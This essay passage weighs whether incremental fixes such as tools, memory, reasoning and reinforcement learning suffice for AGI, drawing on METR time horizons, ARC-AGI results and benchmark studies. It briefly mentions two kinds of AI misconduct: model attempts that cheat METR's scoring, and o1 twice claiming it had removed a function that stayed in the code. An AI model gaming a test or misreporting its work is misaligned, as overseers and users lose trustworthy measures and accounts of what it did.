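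A model that reasons for longer can write down intermediate results and abandon a bad approach. Training is a one-off expense, but the user pays for long reasoning with every answer, and the returns diminish. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tried to find the budget above which a person is better value than a model. Its test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, by METR's very uncertain estimate. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and no model was worth using beyond a budget of about $3,300.

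Tools require far fewer resources. They fix failures in exact calculation, search and keeping track of where things are. For example, models solved Sotala's sliding puzzle by writing a short program. Tools don't help when the model doesn't use one, or when nobody can turn the problem into a program, as with judging whether a fictional toddler sounds too old. A model can also ignore a tool's output and repeat its own wrong answer after a script has returned the right one.

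Self-checking can fix mistakes that a model could recognize if it looked. The checks that Sotala proposed could run in parallel, and developers could then train the model on the corrected answers so that it learns to get them right without checking. Checking multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and it fails when the checker misses the same mistakes as the writer. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* includes an example from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked o1 to remove an outdated function from some code. Twice it said that it had done so but returned code that still contained the function, and when he pressed it, it suggested a replacement that didn't exist. Its training data probably predated the change to the function, so rereading its answer would not have helped, but running the code or looking up the documentation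 would have.

External memory lets a model use information from earlier work. The scaffold saves notes or past conversations, searches them for passages relevant to the current task, and adds those passages to the text that the model reads. Storage costs little, but the search can miss relevant passages, and a saved mistake can keep causing errors. One of Sotala's readers had turned memory off for programming because a model that misunderstood the code in one chat might carry the misunderstanding into every later one.

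### Herd's case that only integration remains

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, thinks fixes like these are enough. In a comment on Sotala's essay, he wrote that agents built on language models don't need breakthroughs, "just integration and improvement".

Herd says people have all the weaknesses that Sotala lists. People seldom generalize without careful thought, but they get by because they can think carefully when it matters, then remember and reuse their conclusions. Models are already learning when and how to think carefully through reasoning training. They can keep their conclusions through memory systems or through further training on what they have worked out. Since each part exists in an early form, Herd expects developers to reach AGI by connecting and improving them.

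Herd compares a language model to the back of the human cortex, which would be of little use by itself. People also need frontal areas that keep them on task, a hippocampus that can store an event after one exposure, and basal ganglia that help them choose something better than the first idea that comes to mind. A genius with severe amnesia who couldn't stay on task would be almost useless at work. If the comparison is sound, a model that looks hopeless at a job may lack only these supporting parts, and adding them could help with many jobs at once.

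The comparison doesn't show how hard the parts are to build. They could take two years or two decades, and the lack of good versions so far is some evidence that they're hard. Herd's own example was memory. OpenAI had just let ChatGPT remember all its past chats with a user, and he took this as a sign of rapid progress, but he added that it didn't work very well yet.

Training the combined system is another problem. The internet contains trillions of words but few records of an agent using memory, tools and judgement over several weeks. The system would therefore have to learn from its own practice, and feedback on long tasks is slow. Herd replies that people learn to hunt by combining small skills, guessing what they still need to learn, and practising that, rather than by going on thousands of complete hunts and reinforcing the successful ones.

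Herd's disagreement with Sotala is partly about the word "breakthrough". Sotala answered that a single breakthrough, perhaps memory, might be enough to fix the reasoning failures in his essay. Herd doesn't count memory as a breakthrough because add-on memory systems already exist. Their substantive disagreement is therefore about whether searchable notes and occasional retraining can adequately replace continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

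### Hanson and Yudkowsky on many tools or one insight

The economist Robin Hanson defended a broader form of this view in late 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson thought "intelligence" was a name for a large collection of modest tools and a great deal of knowledge. In the economy, most innovations are small, and even important ones soon spread as firms copy, trade and hire from one another. He expected AI to progress the same way, through thousands of improvements from many teams, with no single discovery accounting for most of the gain. He had some sympathy for Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, because its builders took seriously how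 much a mind has to know.

Yudkowsky's best argument compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large but similar in design, and the two lines separated only several million years ago. He thought this was too little time for evolution to have produced thousands of complicated new mental tools, so a few changes to a general design must have made possible nearly everything that people can do and chimpanzees can't. He also thought a well-designed learner would pick up facts for itself, making the labour of building Cyc unnecessary. He expected that such a system would then improve its own design.

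Hanson had a good reply about the chimpanzees. He argued that people pulled ahead once they could copy one another's discoveries, which let culture accumulate. The gain was enormous, but it came from better sharing, and modern economies already share innovations widely.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and within days was better than the program that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky thought it significant that one fairly simple design had replaced centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game. Hanson answered that a powerful tool for one narrow task like Go doesn't show that a single tool could do most tasks.

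Evidence from language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since a general learning method got far more common sense from text than people managed to enter by hand. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, that method also works across a very wide range of tasks. But it needs an immense amount of content, as Hanson expected, and recent progress has come from a growing number of separate fixes. The improvements have spread quickly, and the lead has passed back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic.

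Whether AI progress has depended on a big insight depends partly on how far back you look. Nearly all the leading models share a single design, the transformer, which dates from 2017 and looks a lot like one big insight. Someone could accept this and still think that no further insight is necessary. Hanson's position also doesn't imply that AGI is close, because a mind made of many tools may need many more of them, and he expected progress to be slow.

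### How small gains can look like a leap

Even if every improvement is small, the overall gain can seem sudden. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | 69 |
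| 0.999 | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 1,000-step task from almost zero to more than a third. The last column comes from solving pⁿ = s for n, where p is the accuracy per step, n is the number of steps and s is the chance of completing them all. This gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). When errors are rare and s is 50%, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. A self-check that catches nine errors in ten increases that length tenfold.

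*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. But the calculation doesn't show that progress will continue, because each further doubling requires developers to halve the error rate again, and the formula doesn't account for how hard that is.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how models behave over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task supplied all the necessary knowledge and required no planning, so any failure would be in carrying out the steps.

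Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But without written reasoning, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy on each turn had stayed at 99%, falling to half would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones could already do each step. Combining several parallel answers from a model didn't produce the same gain.

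Accuracy also got worse as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an invented one containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more errors they put in the record, the lower accuracy fell. Their explanation is that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models were unaffected.

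Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

These results strengthen the case that Apple's long puzzles measured execution more than reasoning. They also show that two incremental fixes help in different ways. Larger models carry out each step more reliably, and reasoning keeps one error from leading to the next. But looking up numbers and adding them is about as simple as a long task can be, and the experiment didn't test what happens when a model has to work out the plan itself.

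### The coding agents of late 2025

Programming is the best real example of gradual progress that felt like a leap. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models, and named their lack of continual learning as a main reason. Others thought agents would need to be a hundred times more reliable or have a new architecture. In October, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work.

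Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool. The main cause was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. According to 80,000 Hours, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could finally leave an agent to do a substantial project on its own. Some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

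There had been no visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed blockers. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours account, thinks scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again, making mistakes at each step rare enough that handing a well-specified task to an AI was quicker than doing it yourself. He is inferring this from outside the companies, but it fits the broader data. Epoch AI's index of 40 benchmarks began rising faster when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, then kept rising at about the same rate, with no further jump at the end of 2025.

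Simple arithmetic shows why users might all change their minds at about the same time. Suppose a task would take you eight hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes one. If you do the task yourself whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than one time in eight. For a half-hour task that takes 20 minutes to describe and check, the agent has to succeed more than two times in three. Agents therefore become much more attractive once they can attempt long tasks, even unreliably, provided that failures are easy to spot.

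This is strong evidence that agents can be useful without continual learning. Patel's claim was closer to saying that they can't replace an employee without it, and the evidence against that is weaker. Programming also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, and the companies had made programming their top priority, so the episode doesn't show whether the same approach works elsewhere.

### METR's time horizons

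The most influential measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. Reviewers look for attempts that cheated the scoring, and METR fits a curve to the results that amounts to

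P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success declines, and h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h.

These are approximate values, most of them from the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
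| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Many programmers reversed their opinion of agents between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though the horizon less than doubled in that time. This supports the idea that steady progress had crossed a threshold of usefulness.

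Horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of all computing spending. A company can multiply a small budget many times over in a year, but it can't keep doing so once that budget is most of its total spending.

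The newest estimates are the least certain. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At an 80% success rate, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours.

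In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement.

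### Do errors strike at random?

The calculation with pⁿ assumes that every step carries the same independent risk. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data fairly well. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a three-hour one. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every four months, going from 50% to 99% on the same tasks would take about two years. People's success declined more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate implies, perhaps because they are better at recovering from earlier mistakes.

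But independent errors can't explain METR's results when a model attempts the same task repeatedly. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. 80,000 Hours describes this split as METR's general rule of thumb for tasks at the 50% level. If errors were random and occurred at the rate this horizon implies, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on at most about 7% of such tasks, not the roughly two thirds that METR found.

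Ord's smooth curve can still hold on average, because it can result from mixing tasks that a model nearly always completes with tasks that it nearly always fails. But whether the model completes a particular task depends much more on the task than on luck.

This limits how much greater reliability can help. If you can recognize a correct result, extra attempts may rescue the middle third of tasks, which would raise the success rate from about half to about two thirds. They don't help with the third that always fails, so a company would still need human staff for that work. Reinforcement learning also gets no signal from those tasks unless somebody supplies easier versions or partial credit.

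The next model may complete tasks that the current one always fails. Horizons could hardly have grown from seconds to hours if newer models hadn't completed many tasks that earlier ones couldn't. Larger models, better training data and better scaffolds all presumably contributed. So the fact that models fail some tasks every time counts against the simplest argument that incremental fixes are enough, in which models already have every ability and only need to make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't show that the missing abilities require a breakthrough.

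### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR keeps its tasks tidy so that a program can score them. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks this makes the results nearly meaningless as a guide to automation. He points to differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: nobody has to cooperate or compete, few tasks involve scarce resources, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. His objection is fair if someone reads the horizon as a forecast about jobs, but he goes too far when he says that it is hard to find anything of substance in it. A rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours on the same kind of task is a large change in ability.

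METR's human times may also be longer than an employee would need, because its contractors see the code for the first time. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee who knows the code well might sometimes need only a tenth as long, so a "12-hour" task could take that employee a morning or less.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. On real tasks at Google, models reached 80% success on work that takes a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after he adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If unfamiliarity slowed METR's contractors by the full factor of ten, a gap of three to four times would remain, which the messiness of real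 work could plausibly explain.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This slow growth is a more serious problem for the positive case than the size of the gap, because steady doubling would soon make up for a fixed difference. The comparison is imperfect because researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve. But Hong also found a shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

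## Whether fixing one gap improves the rest

Giving a model a calculator helps it with arithmetic in every subject, but training Bhatia's small 15-puzzle model on nearly solved boards would probably help it only with nearly solved boards. The case for incremental fixes depends on how many of them help as broadly as the calculator. If most fixes help with only one kind of task, new gaps may turn up as fast as developers close old ones, because people keep bringing models new kinds of work. If fixes come from a shared improvement, such as better general reasoning, closing one gap should also narrow others that nobody has noticed yet.

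These hypotheses make different predictions about tasks that nobody trained for. Suppose developers spend a year closing gaps, and someone then writes a hundred simple tasks that the developers have never seen. The new models would fail about as many as the old ones if repairs are local, but far fewer if repairs share a cause. Sotala's claim that models generalize poorly implies the first result. A repair could also help with similar tasks but no others.

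This test works only if the author doesn't pick tasks because models fail them. An author who discards every task that a model passes will end up with a list of failures whichever hypothesis is true.

### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the best-known test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, the solver sees only a few examples of it, and the official test puzzles are secret.

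Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists typical rules, such as objects moving as if pulled by gravity. In a simple puzzle of that type, the first example might have a red cell near the top of the input and the same cell on the bottom row of the output. This fits the rule "move coloured cells to the bottom row". But in the second example a blue cell comes down and stops on top of a grey block, so the rule must be that cells fall until something blocks them. The solver then has to produce the whole output grid for a new input. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

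For years, AI systems did badly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that larger language models didn't help much, and that models without reasoning training still performed poorly in March 2026. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 55.5% with test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on each puzzle before answering it. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached about 88%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that this result cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle, and that a similar one cost about $12 per puzzle a year later.

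ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may require several rules in sequence, and people need about five minutes to solve one. Leading models initially scored in the low single digits. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model takes a, the model earns (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

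A model that matched people on the first level of every game and failed everything else would therefore score about 6.7%. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it was failing even the introductory levels or completing them inefficiently. Squaring also exaggerates improvement near the top. A model that finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%, and it could reach 100% just by reducing its actions to the baseline.

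| Version | Release | Early scores | High scores in 2026 | Time until a model passed 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 97.5% | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Low single digits | 91.25% | At most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 81.2% with the standard scaffold, 100% with a provider's own settings | About 5 months with a provider's settings; not yet with the standard scaffold |

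In the newest results, from December 2026, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored only 70.3% with the standard scaffold, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The latest detailed costs are for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives about $26,000 for its best standard run and $19,000 for its 99.9% run, or roughly $475 and $340 per game. Thinking harder made the standard runs cheaper because the model used fewer actions. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,000.

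Each new version restored the gap, but for a shorter time than the last. The gap's return is weak evidence that repairs are local, since the foundation designs each version around what current models can't do. The shrinking time needed to close the gap is better evidence for a shared cause, but companies were also spending far more on training by 2026, and they could have used the money to fix the gaps each version exposed separately.

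### What closed the gaps

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of the repairs helped only on the kind of puzzle they targeted. While solving one of its secret puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC data uses, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or given the code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It also describes how a company could train for the test without seeing the secret puzzles. A model generates millions of similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, until few of the secret puzzles differ much from those it has practised on.

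Small specialised models show how little general ability the older versions of ARC require. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1, though there is no reason to expect it could do an unrelated task such as writing an email. It solved only about 17% in version 2, so its skill carried over poorly even to harder puzzles in the same format.

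This doesn't show that the large models succeeded in the same way. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 set, but the main change from its earlier models was general reasoning training. That training looks like a fix with wide effects, because it also improved performance in mathematics and programming.

Claude Opus 5 is a harder case. In July 2026 it raised the record on the third version from 7.8% to 30.2%. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning and observed the model translating games into algebra. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics,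 Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

Scaffolds give a clearer comparison, since they leave the model unchanged. A scaffold from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored zero with or without it, so the benefit was local. OpenAI, by contrast, got large gains from two general settings that could help with any long task. One lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarizes old material when the text gets too long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completes all six levels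 of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under official conditions. It scored 38.3% on the benchmark, compared with 7.8% in the official test.

Chollet accepted the distinction between scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark and general settings that every customer can use. He objects only to the scaffolds, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The settings behind Astra's 99.9% also preserve its reasoning and condense long conversations, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% probably comes more from memory than from hints about the games.

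A fix for one gap can also become a general improvement. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Astra later did something similar without that scaffold, writing the rules in its own shorthand. The foundation had expected good ideas to move from scaffolds into models this way. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of how OpenAI trained o1.

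It is less clear how much closing the ARC gap helps with other tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as requiring models to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, as real tasks do. If so, a model that plays almost perfectly should also be broadly competent. Yet GPT-6 Astra did poorly on intuitive visual questions and on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These scores show that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test everything a model was missing. But the model might have done even worse without the abilities that helped it with the games, so the gaps could still share a cause.

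The foundation thinks progress is uneven because reasoning models can automate any field in which they already have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback, but their reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to that knowledge. This overstates the difference, because familiar content helps people reason too. Psychologists have found that few people can work out which cards to turn over to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most can when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer. The question is how much worse models reason without familiar content.

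### Familiar problems with small changes

Researchers try to measure this drop with altered-problem tests, in which they change a problem that models can solve and see whether the models still succeed. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates so they could vary the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed.

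Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones, apparently because a number near the end of a word problem usually has to go into the calculation. Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, about 65 points. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 18.

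Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns and not really reasoning. But o1-preview did better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI couldn't have trained it on these questions because it was released a month before the study appeared. Reasoning training had evidently reduced, but not removed, a weakness that this test had yet to expose.

In their 2024 knights-and-knaves study, whose models both memorized and generalized, Xie and colleagues measured memorization by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its solved puzzles that it gets wrong after a small logical change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles but fails the altered version of 40% of those scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A model scores zero if it solves no puzzles, or if it solves them all both before and after the change. After training, the models had high memorization scores on the puzzles they had practised.

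The later *MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, made harder changes, rewriting 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Scores fell by about 16 points for o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and about 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Models sometimes used the old method without checking whether it still applied. Part of the drop is unsurprising because the rewritten problems were also harder. All these models are also now old. Ning's games are a more recent test of the same weakness, and Opus 5's result on them suggests that unfamiliar combinations could still cause models trouble in the summer of 2026.

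### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which could teach a model new ways of reasoning or make it more reliable at using what it had already learned from text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which it does by giving models many attempts at each problem.

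Their measure is success in k attempts, or pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even a rare success becomes likely when k is large. Here is an invented example with two problems, A and B:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
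|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful because people want the answer on the first try. But the original could occasionally solve both problems, and the trained model can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models, which had not undergone the reinforcement learning, overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning by hand on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution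 for 24 out of 25. Programs that must pass a set of tests are even harder to get right by chance.

They concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did increase the number of problems the trained model could solve. If this holds generally, the breadth of a model's abilities depends on its pretraining data or on a stronger model to learn from, and reinforcement learning can improve only the abilities it already has.

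Several replies dispute this. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL that much longer training lets models solve problems the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training in stages, from easier problems to harder ones. Starting with easier problems makes sense because a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

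*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving the simple skills that make them up. Arithmetic shows why this could work. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than one time in three, so without learning any new steps, the model can now do something it almost never did before.

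Part of this dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible token, so in a strict sense it could already write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limit the number of attempts to realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. Their experiments used fairly small open models and the modest training runs of early 2025. A model fresh from pretraining seems very unlikely to produce one of the mathematical proofs of 2026 even once in a thousand tries, though this is a guess.

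*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the research, describes a sensible middle position, in which reinforcement learning mostly makes success more frequent where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly finds some evidence in earlier work that models learn to combine old skills, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

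An ability doesn't have to be new to help in many subjects. If a model sometimes checks its work and training makes it do so every time, the training only strengthens an existing habit, but the benefit could reach every subject. Performance outside the subject of the training is better evidence than whether the ability is new, and here the results are mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on written solutions did. But it also cites work in which the learned reasoning helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones, and work in which models improved by picking up superficial shortcuts. These results suggest that fixing one gap improves other abilities only partly, and perhaps least on messy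 tasks.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Experiments on single models are slow, and another approach is to look across many models at once. Epoch AI does this for its capabilities index. It gives each model m one number for ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

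When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A single number per model fits fairly well. It would fit badly if one model were very good at programming and very bad at mathematics while the next was the reverse.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the patterns that account for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. The main pattern was that models that scored high on one benchmark tended to score high on the others, even in different subjects. A second, much smaller pattern distinguished models that are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called this "Claudiness" because versions of Claude showed it most clearly.

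This is hard to reconcile with the view that models merely collect unrelated tricks. It also qualifies Karpathy's remark that abilities don't improve together in models as they do in people, because across models they largely do. But a common factor doesn't make any one model well-rounded. If one model scores 80% in mathematics and 40% in vision, and the next scores 90% and 50%, both scores have risen together, but the gap between them is still 40 points.

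A common factor in the scores also doesn't prove that one repair caused the others. A company might have separate teams for mathematics, programming and vision, each making fixes that don't help the other two subjects. If all three teams make progress every year, the scores will still rise together. More computing power could have the same effect by giving each team more to work with. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare models of similar age and size, or deliberately improve one ability and see what else changes.

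Psychologists had a version of this argument a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain this. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if every test drew on a random sample of many small, independent abilities, because any two tests would share some of them. Thomson's account would fit Robin Hanson's view of AI, in which intelligence consists of many modest tools. Repairing one tool would then help with every task that uses it, even if no single ability underlies all the tasks.

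Existing benchmarks are also a biased sample of what people do. Most have short tasks with answers that a program can check. A factor that covers 40 benchmarks may be of little use for predicting performance on work that no benchmark resembles. ARC-AGI illustrates the risk, since GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the first two versions but only 7.8% on the third, ARC-AGI-3. Epoch's formula can account for this by giving the third version a high difficulty, but only once some scores on it are available.

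### The first-step fallacy

A sceptic can accept all this progress and still doubt that it leads to AGI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s on, objected to the belief that the field had been moving along a continuum towards human-level intelligence, so that every improvement counted as progress towards it. He called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

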